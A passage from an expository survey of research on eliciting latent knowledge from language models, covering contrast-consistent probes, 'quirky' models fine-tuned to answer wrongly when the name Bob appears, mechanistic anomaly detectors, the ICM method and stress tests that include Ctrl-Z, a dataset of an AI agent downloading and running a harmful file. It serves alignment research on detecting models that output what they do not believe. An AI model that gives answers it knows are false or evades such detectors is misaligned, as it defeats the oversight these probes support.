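EleutherAI tested VINC-S on a benchmark of models trained to answer wrongly when the name "Bob" appears in the prompt, rather than on Farquhar's planted features. It fitted probes to easy questions with truthful answers and mainly measured how well they ranked the answers to harder questions in Bob's prompts. Averaged over all layers, VINC-S reached an AUROC of 0.648 with its best settings, compared with 0.611 for PCA and 0.63 for a simple supervised probe that uses the direction from the average false statement to the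 average true one.

All the effects were small, and the team called the project's empirical side largely unsuccessful. Paraphrase invariance "might be slightly useful". Rewarding large variation helped, although the team had expected it not to because it seemed unprincipled. The term for opposite scores was harmful when they averaged over all layers. Schouten and Bloem found nearly the reverse on Llama-2-7B, where consistency was the better guide at the full-stop token. How much each ingredient helps probably depends on the model, the layer and the token.

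### Matched harmful and safe statements

In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) kept the CCS loss unchanged and proposed a way to check the probe after training. Their polarity-aware CCS uses pairs of statements on the same subject, one harmful and one safe. For example, one pair contrasts the safe statement that women are effective leaders in many fields with the harmful statement that women are too emotional to lead. Each statement appears once with the ending "Yes" and once with "No", so the probe produces four probabilities per pair.

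Write $s^+$ and $s^-$ for the safe statement with each ending, and $h^+$ and $h^-$ for the harmful one. The *contradiction index* is

$$CI = p(s^+)\,p(h^+) + p(s^-)\,p(h^-),$$

which is high if the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. The second measure, *polar consistency*, compares accepting one statement with rejecting the other:

$$PC = \pm\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\big(p(s^+) - p(h^-)\big)^2 + \big(p(s^-) - p(h^+)\big)^2\right].$$

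The sign is negative when the probe favours the safe statement with one ending and the harmful statement with the other. Ideally, both measures are close to zero. The first three rows below are invented examples from the paper, and the last shows a probe that has learned nothing.

| Probe | $p(s^+)$ | $p(s^-)$ | $p(h^+)$ | $p(h^-)$ | PC | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours safe statements | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
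| Favours harmful statements | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Contradicts itself | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
| Uninformative | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The first two rows have almost the same values, so the measures don't show whether a model leans towards the safe statements or the harmful ones. Sign ambiguity would make this hard to determine without labels in any case.

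Sadiekh and colleagues applied CCS to 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, CCS separated harmful from safe statements with at least 75% accuracy in 28% of the layers, compared with 1.6% in the smaller models. For the larger models, they report a median contradiction index of 0.41 at this accuracy. A probe that gave 0.71 to every statement it accepted and 0.29 to every statement it rejected would have the same index, so even the successful probes were far from confident and consistent.

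As a control, they replaced the word "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", so that the two statements in a pair no longer contradicted each other. On the larger models, this changed the contradiction index by 0.32 on average, compared with a difference of 0.07 between two datasets that expressed the contrast in different ways. About half of the harmful statements and half of the safe ones contained "not", so a probe that only detected the word couldn't have separated them. The control is good evidence that the scores depend on how "not" changes a sentence's meaning.

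This isn't evidence that the scores reflect what a model believes, because the safe statement in these pairs is also the one that most people consider acceptable to say. Levinstein and Herrmann listed "socially acceptable to assert" among the properties that could be mistaken for truth. Instruction-tuned models scored better, and Sadiekh and colleagues take this as a sign of more coherent internal beliefs, but the tuning could equally have taught the models which statements people approve of.

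### The model's own view and a simulated person's

None of the three repairs separates what a model believes from what a person it simulates would say. Cluster normalisation can remove Alice's opinion when that opinion divides the data into obvious groups, but it would treat any other strong feature the same way. VINC-S adds a condition that a simulated person's beliefs would also meet, and polarity-aware CCS measures whether a view is consistent, regardless of whose it is.

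A model like Chinchilla may not have knowledge of its own, distinct from what the people it simulates believe. A commenter on the post argued that training on human text produces only simulations of people, so a search could find nothing else. The closest thing to the model's own knowledge would be a kind of average human opinion, before the model adapts it to the context, and the commenter would look for it about halfway through the layers. On this account, a model might acquire its own view only through later training that rewards it for playing one consistent character.

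Farquhar and colleagues add that in more capable systems the simulated party needn't be human. A misaligned system might contain a good model of an aligned one, or of a system just like itself except that it is wrong on the point in question. They find it moderately plausible that a model stores its own knowledge differently from the knowledge it attributes to others, but they tried and failed to think of a property that a search could use to tell the two apart.

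Their post names three results that would substantially change their minds:

- a demonstration, from the workings of a model, that it encodes its own knowledge differently from simulated knowledge;
- an unsupervised loss whose logic gives strong reason to expect the model's own knowledge;
- an objective way to tell whether that knowledge is among the features a search has found.

They think they disagree most with Burns and his co-authors on the last point. In their view, the CCS paper gives no evidence that CCS ever recovered the model's own knowledge, because it could have reached the same accuracy by recovering the beliefs of a simulated person who agreed with the human labels most of the time.

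## Tests on models trained to answer wrongly

Testing whether a probe detects what a model knows or only what it outputs requires a model that has the right answer but gives a wrong one. Burns and colleagues knew of no such test. Their misleading prefix changed the answers of only one model, and perhaps only by confusing it. Mallen and Belrose, both at EleutherAI, created a test in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) by training models to make a particular mistake.

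### Alice and Bob

Each model is given an addition equation and the name of one of two characters, and predicts whether that character would call the equation true. Alice adds correctly, while Bob believes that the first digit of every sum is one higher than it is.

| Equation | Alice's answer | Bob's answer | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 29 = 32 | True | False | 1/4 |
| 3 + 29 = 42 | False | True | 1/4 |
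| 3 + 29 = 37 | False | False | 1/2 |

Equations that both characters reject make up half the data. Without them, a model could do well by checking only for Bob's mistake, and wouldn't have to learn addition.

Mallen and Belrose fine-tuned (further trained) eight open models on this data. The models had between 410 million and 12 billion parameters and included Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Each model had three versions: one trained with the name before the equation, one with the name after it, and one with a mixture of 13 wordings. This gave 24 "quirky" models.

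A problem counts as easy if the shorter of the two numbers has at most two digits, and hard if it has at least four. In Alice's prompts, the models' own answers reached an average AUROC of 0.97 on easy problems and 0.89 on hard ones, so the models could usually do even the hard sums.

In the main test, the researchers train a probe on Alice's easy problems and then use it to classify Bob's hard ones. This simulates training a probe on questions that people can check and the model answers truthfully, then using it on questions that people can't check and the model answers falsely. The researchers can still score the probe because they know the correct sums.

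In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to read either. This resembles ARC's problem of two reporters with the same training loss, but here the alternative to the truth is the model's own output instead of a human simulator. Anyone can check an addition with pencil and paper, so the test can't distinguish what is true from what a careful person would say.

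### How the probes did on Bob's problems

Three of the supervised probes use activations from the last token before the answer: logistic regression, *difference-in-means* and linear discriminant analysis. Difference-in-means uses the direction from the average false example to the average true one. Linear discriminant analysis starts from the same averages and adjusts for how the activations vary around them. CCS, PCA on contrast differences and another logistic regression probe use contrast pairs.

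The researchers used labelled examples from the training data to set which direction of each unsupervised probe counted as "true". A probe could therefore score below 0.5 on Bob's problems, which the CCS paper's scoring method did not allow. The figures are AUROCs against the correct answers on Bob's hard problems, averaged over the eight models.

| Probe | Name first | Name last | 13 wordings | Average |
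|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| CCS | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| PCA | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| CCS, trained on all the data | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| PCA, trained on all the data | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

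On average, CCS and PCA did slightly worse than logistic regression on contrast pairs, but the results with one wording and with 13 were very different. With one wording, CCS averaged 0.81 and logistic regression on the same pairs averaged 0.78. With a mixture of 13 wordings, CCS and PCA were close to chance, while logistic regression still reached 0.70. The models hadn't got worse at addition, since their own answers to Alice's hard problems scored 0.88 with the mixture.

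A likely reason is that the paired texts end in "True" and "False" in some wordings, "Yes" and "No" in others, and "right" and "wrong" in another. The pairs then differ in several ways besides truth, and on Emmons's reading, CCS should have trouble with such pairs. Mallen and Belrose find the result worrying because the mixture is the most natural of the three designs.

The last two probes in the table are CCS and PCA trained on both characters' problems at every difficulty. They test what should be the great advantage of unsupervised methods, that they can train on questions people can't answer. Their scores fell almost to chance. On Llama-2-7B, CCS scored 0.86 with the name first and 0.23 with the name last. Unlike Alice's problems alone, the full data contain a difference between the two characters, and the experiments with "Banana" and "Shed" suggest that such a difference can easily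 mislead an unsupervised probe. Mallen and Belrose conclude that CCS and PCA gain nothing directly from being unsupervised.

### Middle layers, late layers and random directions

In the middle layers, supervised probes trained on Alice's problems reliably kept tracking the correct answer in Bob's prompts. In later layers, they often tracked the answer the model was about to output instead, and many then did much worse than chance.

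The choice of layer therefore matters a lot, and in practice nobody would have correct labels for Bob's problems to guide it. Mallen and Belrose take the earliest layer at which a probe reaches at least 95% of the best margin over chance on the kind of data it was trained on. If the best layer has an AUROC of 0.98, its margin over the chance level of 0.5 is 0.48, and they take the first layer to reach 0.956.

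CCS and PCA did better here. When they found anything, they almost never switched to tracking the model's output, even in late layers. Their scores on Alice's easy problems also predicted their scores on Bob's hard ones, so a researcher could tell in advance which of these probes to trust. The contrast pairs explain part of the improvement, since logistic regression on pairs also switched less often than logistic regression on the prompt alone.

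Probes trained on *Bob's* labels likewise still gave Bob's answers on Alice's prompts. The models apparently represent both characters' answers whichever name is in the prompt. That is good news for ELK, because the correct answer remains available when the model outputs something else. It also means that the activations contain at least two truth-like features, only one of which tracks the truth.

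Truth was unusually easy to find in these models. Mallen and Belrose drew directions at random and oriented them using Alice's easy problems. In the final layer, about one direction in a hundred reached an AUROC of at least 0.8 on Bob's problems, as good as the best supervised method. Picking one candidate in a hundred takes fewer than seven bits of information, and Burns was willing to accept ten.

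The researchers also tested whether the models use the information the probes detect. They reflected the activations at one layer across the plane perpendicular to a probe's direction, so that an activation on the "true" side moved to the "false" side, and then let the model continue. Reflecting along the difference-in-means direction changed the answers much more than using the directions from logistic regression or linear discriminant analysis. So a direction can predict the truth well without having much effect on the model's answers. Even the difference-in-means direction had a fairly small effect in the middle layers, where it transferred best.

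### The share of the gap recovered

In 2024 Mallen and Belrose, now with further co-authors, extended the test to 12 datasets and 96 models. The new questions covered subjects such as capital cities, the populations of cities, science and the sentiment of texts, and Bob had a different faulty rule for each. They measured success as the share of a gap:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{probe in Bob's prompts} - \text{model in Bob's prompts}}{\text{model in Alice's prompts} - \text{model in Bob's prompts}}$$

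All three quantities are AUROCs against the correct answers. The addition data from 2023 can serve as an example. The models scored 0.89 on Alice's hard problems. A model that copied Bob perfectly would score 0.33 on his, because it would reject every true equation, accept a third of the false ones, and reject the other two-thirds, which count as ties. Difference-in-means scored 0.81, so it would recover

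$$\frac{0.81 - 0.33}{0.89 - 0.33} = \frac{0.48}{0.56} \approx 86\%$$

of the gap. A probe that guessed at random would score 0.5 and recover 30%. The measure gives credit for merely not being wrong in Bob's way, so a share of 60%, say, is less impressive than it sounds. The shares also become erratic when the model does about equally well for both characters, because the denominator is then close to zero. The researchers therefore averaged the AUROCs before dividing.

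Logistic regression on contrast pairs did best on the 12 datasets, recovering 89% of the gap. When it was trained only on easy questions and tested on hard ones, it recovered 75%. Without the change in difficulty, CCS and PCA each recovered 66%, ordinary logistic regression recovered 81%, and difference-in-means, which did best on addition alone, recovered 76%. The best supervised probe seems to depend on the task, but the unsupervised methods came last on average in both versions of the experiment.

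### Flagging answers with an unusual cause

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* is less ambitious than using a probe to read the right answer. It aims to detect when a model produces an answer by unusual internal processing, so that people know not to rely on it. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (November 2022). In the vault example, the predicted video normally shows a diamond because the diamond is there. If a robber has swapped it for a fake, the video looks the same, but for a different reason. A detector that picked up this difference could flag the prediction without identifying what the robber did.

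This differs from looking for strange inputs, because a model may process an ordinary input in a strange way. ARC gives the example of a character in a story who gets a factual question wrong. The model may have written the wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one, or because it predicts that the character doesn't. A good detector that had only seen the first kind of case should flag the second.

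ARC wanted to find an explanation of the model's normal behaviour and check whether it covers the new case. Mallen and Belrose used a statistical profile instead. They collected the outputs of the probes at every layer for Alice's easy problems, and fitted a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to them. The detector then measures how far a new problem lies from the centre, taking into account which outputs normally go together:

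$$\text{distance} = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

Here $x$ is the list of probe outputs, $\mu$ is its average on the normal data, and $\Sigma$ is a table of how the outputs vary together. Suppose there are only two layers, whose outputs average zero, have a standard deviation of 3, and have a correlation of 0.95. Outputs of (3, 3) then have a distance of about 1, while (3, −3) has a distance of 6.3, because the two layers rarely disagree this much even though each output is only one standard deviation from its average. Bob's prompts could well produce such disagreements, since supervised probes in the middle and late layers often give different answers on them.

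The detector distinguished Bob's hard problems from Alice's hard problems almost perfectly, although it had not been trained on either. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.982 with PCA probes to 0.996 with linear discriminant analysis, and was 0.993 with CCS.

But all the normal examples contained the name "Alice" and all the abnormal ones "Bob", so the detector may have been responding only to the new name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, gave each character type 16 names, trained the detectors on four of the truthful names, and tested them on other names of both types. In a comparison on Mistral-7B, detection got worse or stayed about the same on every dataset except modular addition, and on many it got much worse.

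Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked across all the models and tasks. The best one they report had an average AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral-7B but only 0.791 on Llama-3.1-8B, even though it could use unlabelled examples of the test data. On Llama's non-arithmetic datasets, average scores were all below 0.8 and many were close to chance.

On Mistral-7B, the best detector was also nearly as good at picking out Bob's prompts when his answer agreed with Alice's (0.926) as when it didn't (0.964). By ARC's standard, it could be right to flag the prompts where they agree, because a faulty rule that happens to give the correct answer is still an unusual cause. But an alarm is then poor evidence that the answer is false.

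ARC kept looking for the kind of explanation that these detectors do without. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), it sought a precise theory of estimates that treat quantities as unrelated until someone finds a connection, and it called this problem central to its approach to ELK. In an interview with Filan (2023), Xu described the hope that such a theory would yield a mathematical definition of an anomaly. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* still includes ELK among the problems that the explanations should help to solve, but ARC no longer pursues most of the approaches in its original report. Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026), written on his return as executive director, sets out a plan to explain how neural networks produce their behaviour, use this to predict how they will behave in new situations, and train them accordingly. He doesn't mention ELK by name.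 In a footnote, he keeps the related idea of training a model on the causes of what it observes, but says ARC hasn't spent much time on it recently because finding explanations at all is probably the bottleneck. ELK now looks more like a hoped-for use of ARC's research than its immediate goal. Christiano puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious aims before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%.

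### Errors that nobody installed

The results on quirky models may be too favourable to probes because of how the models were trained to make errors. The obvious way to judge an equation as Bob would is to work out the true sum and then raise its first digit. A model that does this must compute the truth to get the answer wrong, so it is unsurprising that a probe can find the truth on Bob's prompts. The other datasets have different errors, but fine-tuning also rewards every model for answering correctly as Alice, which favours keeping the correct answer available.

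Johnston and colleagues saw something similar during training. Their models often learned to answer the questions correctly before they learned to treat Bob's differently, so in those cases the false answers seem to have been added to an existing skill. Mallen and Belrose changed the weights as little as they could, but they warn that the fine-tuning probably overwrote some of the model's natural workings. Representing two characters also takes far less room in the activations than representing all the people a model has read about. Mallen and Belrose think it implausible that, in most contexts, a model represents what Jennifer Aniston knows.

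A model that develops an error on its own may have no truthful mode to compare with. It could use one faulty method for every question, which gives the right answer whenever people can check and fails only when they can't. A probe trained on the checkable questions might then learn to track the faulty method's output, and an anomaly detector would classify that method as normal. Mallen and Belrose acknowledge this case, which is close to the one that worries ARC, but did not test it.

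In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed several small-scale versions of its problem, such as a grid world with a robber, a diamond and two cameras. It expected these to be easy and predicted that simply training a classifier to spot the tampering should work. It saw very little reason for the human simulator to be simpler to learn in such small worlds. Success on addition problems is therefore compatible with ARC's fears about much larger models.

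Mallen and Belrose suggest a harder test. Researchers would fine-tune a model on human preferences that contain mistakes, with nothing in the prompt to show which judgements are reliable, and see whether a probe detects when the model repeats a mistake it learned.

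## Stress tests of newer unsupervised methods

CCS reads answers from a model's activations without changing the model. In later work, Burns and others tried to produce labels for training a model to give better answers. Finding the right feature matters more in that case, because fine-tuning on labels that track someone's opinion teaches the model to state that opinion as fact, whereas a probe that tracks it only misleads the probe's user.

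In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023), Burns and his co-authors at OpenAI fine-tuned a strong model on labels from a weaker one. The weaker model stood in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. The strong model usually became more accurate than the weaker one, but less accurate than the same model trained on correct labels.

### Labels that predict one another

In June 2025, Wen, Ankner and colleagues did away with the weak labels as well. Burns, by then at Anthropic, was one of the authors. They announced an algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, and describe it fully in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, which they revised in January 2026. ICM uses a pretrained model, which has learned only to predict text, to label claims as true or false. It searches for labels that don't contradict each other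 and that the model can easily predict from one another. The score of a labelled dataset $D$ is

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled examples}) - I(D),$$

where $x_i$ is a claim, $y_i$ its label, and $P$ the probability the model gives that label when the prompt contains the other examples. The sum measures *mutual predictability*. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum that are both labelled true, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

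Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements about what is harmless. None of these three ways of labelling them contains a contradiction:

| Statement | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying is more harmless than honesty | False | True | False |
| Honesty is more harmless than lying | True | False | True |
| Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code | False | True | True |
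| Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests | True | False | False |

C follows no single idea of harmlessness, so its first two labels don't help predict the other two. A and B each follow one idea, but the model assigns A a higher probability because A fits the meaning of "harmless" that the model has learned. ICM can use that meaning to choose between A and B because its labels are words, while CCS can't choose between them because of its sign ambiguity.

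The search works as follows:

1. Give eight examples random labels and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, preferably one logically connected to those already labelled. The search can also return to a labelled example and correct it.
3. Put the other labelled examples in the prompt and choose the label the model finds most likely.
4. If this contradicts an existing label, compare the consistent ways of labelling both examples and keep the one with the highest score.
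5. Accept the change if it raises $U$. If it lowers $U$ by an amount $d$, accept it with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where $T$ falls during the search. With the published settings, a loss of 5 points has a 61% chance of acceptance at the start and a 2% chance after 1,000 steps.
6. Fine-tune the model on the finished labels, or put them in its prompt as examples.

Contradictions affect $U$ very little. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, so a contradiction lowers $U$ by 2. With $\alpha$ at its usual starting value of 50, reducing the probability of a single label from 0.90 to about 0.865 lowers $U$ by the same amount. This may be why maximising $U$ alone left many contradictions, which step 4 has to repair directly.

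ICM uses the model's outputs, which Burns and colleagues deliberately avoided in 2022. It resembles the prompt in Burns's argument about GPT-n, in which a list of correct answers makes further correct answers more likely. But a list of popular misconceptions may also make further misconceptions more likely. Whether ICM finds the truth then depends on which list is more natural for the model on that task.

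### How close ICM came to training with labels

Wen and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B for GSM8K, where the task is to judge solutions to school mathematics problems, and Llama 3.1 70B for the other two datasets. The figures are test accuracies in per cent. The first three columns of results come from fine-tuning on different labels.

| Dataset | ICM labels | Correct or human labels | GPT-4o labels | CCS probe |
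|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 78.1 (correct) | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 92.0 (correct) | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 68.0 | 65.5 (human) | 65.2 | 53.0 |

ICM came within about a point of training on correct labels, and on Alpaca it beat training on human labels. Fine-tuning probably explains part of its lead over CCS.

In Alpaca, the correct answer is whichever of two replies a majority of four people judged more helpful and harmless. A model that predicted human judgement perfectly would get full marks, so the Alpaca result is not evidence of whether ICM can do better than human judgement. TruthfulQA is a better test of that, because its questions are about things people commonly get wrong.

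Another test was to identify which of two blog posts a man wrote, a task people do badly. Five annotators averaged 60%, while ICM reached about 80%, roughly the same as supervision with correct labels. This is good evidence that an unsupervised method can exceed human accuracy. But people's guesses on this task were slightly better than chance, whereas ARC worries about questions on which people are confidently wrong.

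Wen and colleagues also checked whether the model simply tolerated errors in its labels. They added random errors to correct labels until their accuracy matched that of ICM's labels. The ICM labels worked much better as examples in a prompt, perhaps because they fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's remaining errors are systematic, and a model would learn them more readily than random ones.

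Wen and colleagues then trained chat assistants using two *reward models*, which score an assistant's replies during training. They fine-tuned one on 5,000 pairs of replies labelled by their method and the other on production-quality human labels. In the 2025 announcement, they reported that an assistant built from Claude 3.5 Haiku without supervision beat its human-supervised counterpart. In the revised paper, they report that the two assistants tied on average when built from the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. The unsupervised assistant did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code.

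The Sonnet reward model trained without supervision was less accurate on average than the one trained on 5,000 human labels. With Haiku, the unsupervised reward model was slightly more accurate. Wen and colleagues still expect unsupervised methods to outperform human supervision once models are broadly better than people at the tasks, but the results from these two models don't show a trend in that direction.

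Wen and colleagues say ICM's main limit is that it can't elicit a concept unless it is salient to the pretrained model. To show this, they made pairs of poems and counted the one that mentioned the sun as better. ICM did no better than guessing, but this failure is harmless because the model had no knowledge of the made-up preference to elicit. It would be more troubling if the model knew the answer but another concept was more salient to it. They also say that people would still have to check whether the model interprets its instructions as intended.

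### Simpler techniques and an attempt to reproduce ICM

On 23 January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, including Fabien Roger, published *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. Roger had tested untrained CCS probes in 2023 and co-wrote the ICM paper. The group tested several components of ICM without its search for mutually predictable labels.

The crudest technique puts a few examples with *random* labels in the prompt. A better one, *consistent bootstrapping*, first gets the model's answers without examples. It then uses those answers as examples in a new prompt, repeats the process, and removes contradictions after each round. For instance, when two solutions to a problem give different numbers, it marks as true only the one the model is more confident in.

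These figures measure how much of the gap between the original model and one given correct labels each technique closed. The ranges cover different datasets.

| Technique | Labels as examples in the prompt | Labels for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Consistent bootstrapping | 83–100% | 91–99% |

On Alpaca, the model's accuracy when prompted with a single randomly labeled example was within one percentage point of its accuracy with correct labels, so the model mostly learned from the example what the task was. On GSM8K, accuracy was about 61% with random labels and about 68% with correct ones, so the correctness of the labels mattered there.

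PCA and the bimodal search had likewise come close to CCS's performance without using its loss. In both cases, the benchmarks couldn't show that the more complex objective was necessary, because the right feature was easy to find. However, bootstrapping chooses each new label based on earlier ones, so it may raise mutual predictability without directly optimizing for it, much as PCA on contrast pairs rewards some consistency.

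Shrivastava and colleagues also tested a probe based on mutual predictability, and it did about as well as CCS. They explain that mutual predictability, like the confidence loss in CCS, favours a wide separation between the two groups of answers. This agrees with Schouten and Bloem's finding that the confidence loss contributed more than the consistency loss.

Their comparison with ICM is less reliable, because they took its scores from the original paper. When they ran the published code with settings that the ICM authors confirmed, label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On the blog posts it peaked at about 65% and ended near 60%. Other researchers told them of similar problems. Without correct labels, nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked and the search should stop. The original prompts also ended in a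 stray space, which made the model more likely to predict a number next and may have lowered the accuracy of every method that used them.

They found a more serious problem with TruthfulQA, where ICM's consistency rule used the answer key. The rule required two answers to the same question to share a label exactly when the key gave them the same label. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government. The answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong, so the rule forces them to share a label. A model that knows London hosts the British government can then reject Saint Petersburg without knowing anything about it. According to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, removing the consistency rule made the TruthfulQA results only moderately worse, so this leak probably doesn't explain most of the score. But the leak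 weakens the best evidence that ICM resists popular mistakes.

With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, fine-tuning on correct labels gained about 10 points, while the simple techniques mostly gained nothing and some fell to between 50% and 55%. A plausible reason is that a large set of correct labels teaches the model new skills, which methods that rely on its existing knowledge can't do. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test ICM at this size.

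### A theory of why coherence helps

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, try to explain why such methods work. They define the *coherence* of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability according to the model, computed one answer at a time. The more coherent the answers are, the fewer bits it takes to describe them. Suppose the model gives the first answer a probability of 0.5, and the second a probability of 0.9 once it has seen the first. The pair takes $-\log_2 0.5 - \log_2 0.9 \approx 1.15$ bits to describe. If the second probability were 0.1, it would take 4.32 bits. ICM's objective is closely related, but it predicts each label from all the others instead of only the earlier ones.

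Their main theorem concerns learning from $N$ labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The learner looks for the set of answers $\pi$ that maximises

$$\text{accuracy on the labelled examples} - \sqrt{\frac{-2\log_2 P(\pi) + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}},$$

where $P(\pi)$ is the probability of those answers under some prior and $\delta$ is the allowed chance that the guarantee fails. Less coherent answers incur a larger penalty. Qiu and colleagues prove that the best prior, in the sense of giving the highest lower bound on worst-case accuracy, is the one closest to the process that produced the data. They argue that a pretrained model is the best such prior anyone can obtain in practice.

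The theorem doesn't cover ICM directly, because its formula divides by $N$, the number of labelled examples, and ICM has none. Qiu and colleagues offer only a conjecture about when a search without labels reaches the same result. Their theory also predicts success only where the model's prior closely approximates the source of the correct answers. If most people are wrong about something and a model has learned from their text, its prior may favour their mistake, and a more coherent set of answers could be less accurate.

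Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect their simple techniques to bring out superhuman knowledge, because some human beliefs are salient and consistent but wrong. Wen, ICM's first author, is more optimistic, and wrote in a forum discussion that unsupervised and weakly supervised elicitation methods definitely have the potential to work at superhuman levels.

### Three challenges

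In February 2026, much the same group published *Three Concrete Challenges*. The paper, by Canavan and colleagues, argues that the usual benchmarks make unsupervised methods look better than they are. On these benchmarks, no feature is more salient than truth, true and false examples are about equally common, and every question has a definite answer. The study removes each of these advantages in turn.

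It gives each method unlabelled examples of a hard task, labelled examples of an easy one, or both. The methods fall into four groups:

- *Prompting*: the model answers without examples, with randomly labelled examples, or after bootstrapping.
- *Unsupervised probes*: CCS, PCA on contrast differences, and random directions as a baseline.
- *Easy-to-hard probes*: a supervised probe learns from statements about which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that it will also work on the hard task.
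- *New combinations*: one probe minimises the CCS loss on the hard task and a supervised loss on the easy one together, and several *ensembles* combine the scores of many probes.

Canavan and colleagues did not test ICM or any method that fine-tunes the model. They used bootstrapping as a substitute that needs less compute, so the study is only indirect evidence about ICM. They gave the unsupervised probes some help by choosing the layer on which CCS did best on ordinary GSM8K problems. They also oriented the probes with correct labels, so sign ambiguity can't explain a failure.

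### Features that compete with truth

The first tests used Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of solutions to GSM8K problems, one right and one wrong. Canavan and colleagues picked one solution in each pair at random and gave it an irrelevant feature. In one version, the prompt said that a professor gave the same answer. In the second, the solution had extra punctuation, and in the third, it was written in the past or future tense.

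Adding the professor lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed most results by less than 5 points, and a different tense changed them by less than 2. Laurito and colleagues' cluster normalisation, which had reduced the effect of Alice's opinion on CCS in film reviews, made no appreciable difference to the professor's effect.

Some of the loss may come from reasonable deference. The model had to judge each solution without working through the problem, so it was often unsure. Professors are usually right about school mathematics, and nothing in the prompt indicated that this one was right only half the time. The result still matters for elicitation, because a method that yields the expert's opinion can't be used to correct the expert's mistakes. But the model may not have known the right answer when it followed the professor.

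Two other datasets contained the competing feature from the start. LIAR contains political statements from a fact-checking website, labeled for factual correctness and political leaning, and the two labels are uncorrelated. When the prompt's question was about political leaning, every method's answers matched leaning better than correctness. This was still true of every method except ensembles of PCA directions when the question was about correctness.

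Civil Comments contains reader comments from news sites, with labels for several kinds of incivility. The prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, but the answers of nearly every method matched toxicity at least about as well as they matched sexual explicitness. Only bootstrapping avoided this failure, and it had failed on LIAR, where PCA ensembles were the exception. Someone without labels could not have known which method to use for which dataset.

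Canavan and colleagues suggest that political leaning and toxicity are more salient in the model. They infer this from which feature the methods found, so it isn't yet an independent explanation. A model of this size may also not encode whether many political claims are correct, in which case leaning would be the clearest feature left to detect.

Unlike Farquhar's experiments with Banana, Shed and Alice, these tests use real text from LIAR and Civil Comments, where the competing features occur naturally and are ones people care about. They also show that the problem isn't limited to CCS and its relatives, since it affected prompting and probes trained on labelled easy examples.

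### Training sets with few counterexamples

Angsten and Hays found in 2023 that an uneven split of answers can hurt CCS, because subtracting the group means removes part of the effect of truth. Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct GSM8K solutions in the training data from 0% to 100%. As expected, CCS and PCA did much worse when all the solutions were correct. But they were surprised that both methods did at least about as well with only incorrect solutions as with a balanced set.

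One possible reason is that some wrong solutions are more obviously wrong than others. Suppose the differences between paired activations along the truth direction are −4, −2 and −0.5 for three wrong solutions. Subtracting their mean leaves about −1.8, +0.2 and +1.7. These values still vary along the truth direction, so a search could find that direction and use it to rank new solutions. Correct solutions might vary less. Canavan and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

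The more realistic test was to spot an attack by an AI agent. The dataset, Ctrl-Z, has 3,438 sequences of ten computer commands that an agent ran. In the malicious sequences, the agent downloads and runs a harmful file. Canavan and colleagues trained the methods on sets in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe, and measured how well each method ranked safe sequences above malicious ones.

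When 99% or 100% of the examples were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe on Llama 3.1 70B exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, reaching 0.87. It had learned from comparisons of numbers and never trained on the commands, so the uneven split couldn't affect it. But on the 8B model it scored only 0.67, while CCS reached 0.75 with balanced data.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues add in a post about the study that unsupervised methods did badly on Ctrl-Z even with balanced data, partly because they picked up features such as length. The dataset may have made the task easier in one respect. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and no commands in the malicious ones, so a method could classify some sequences correctly by recognising that model's style.

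### Questions with no definite answer

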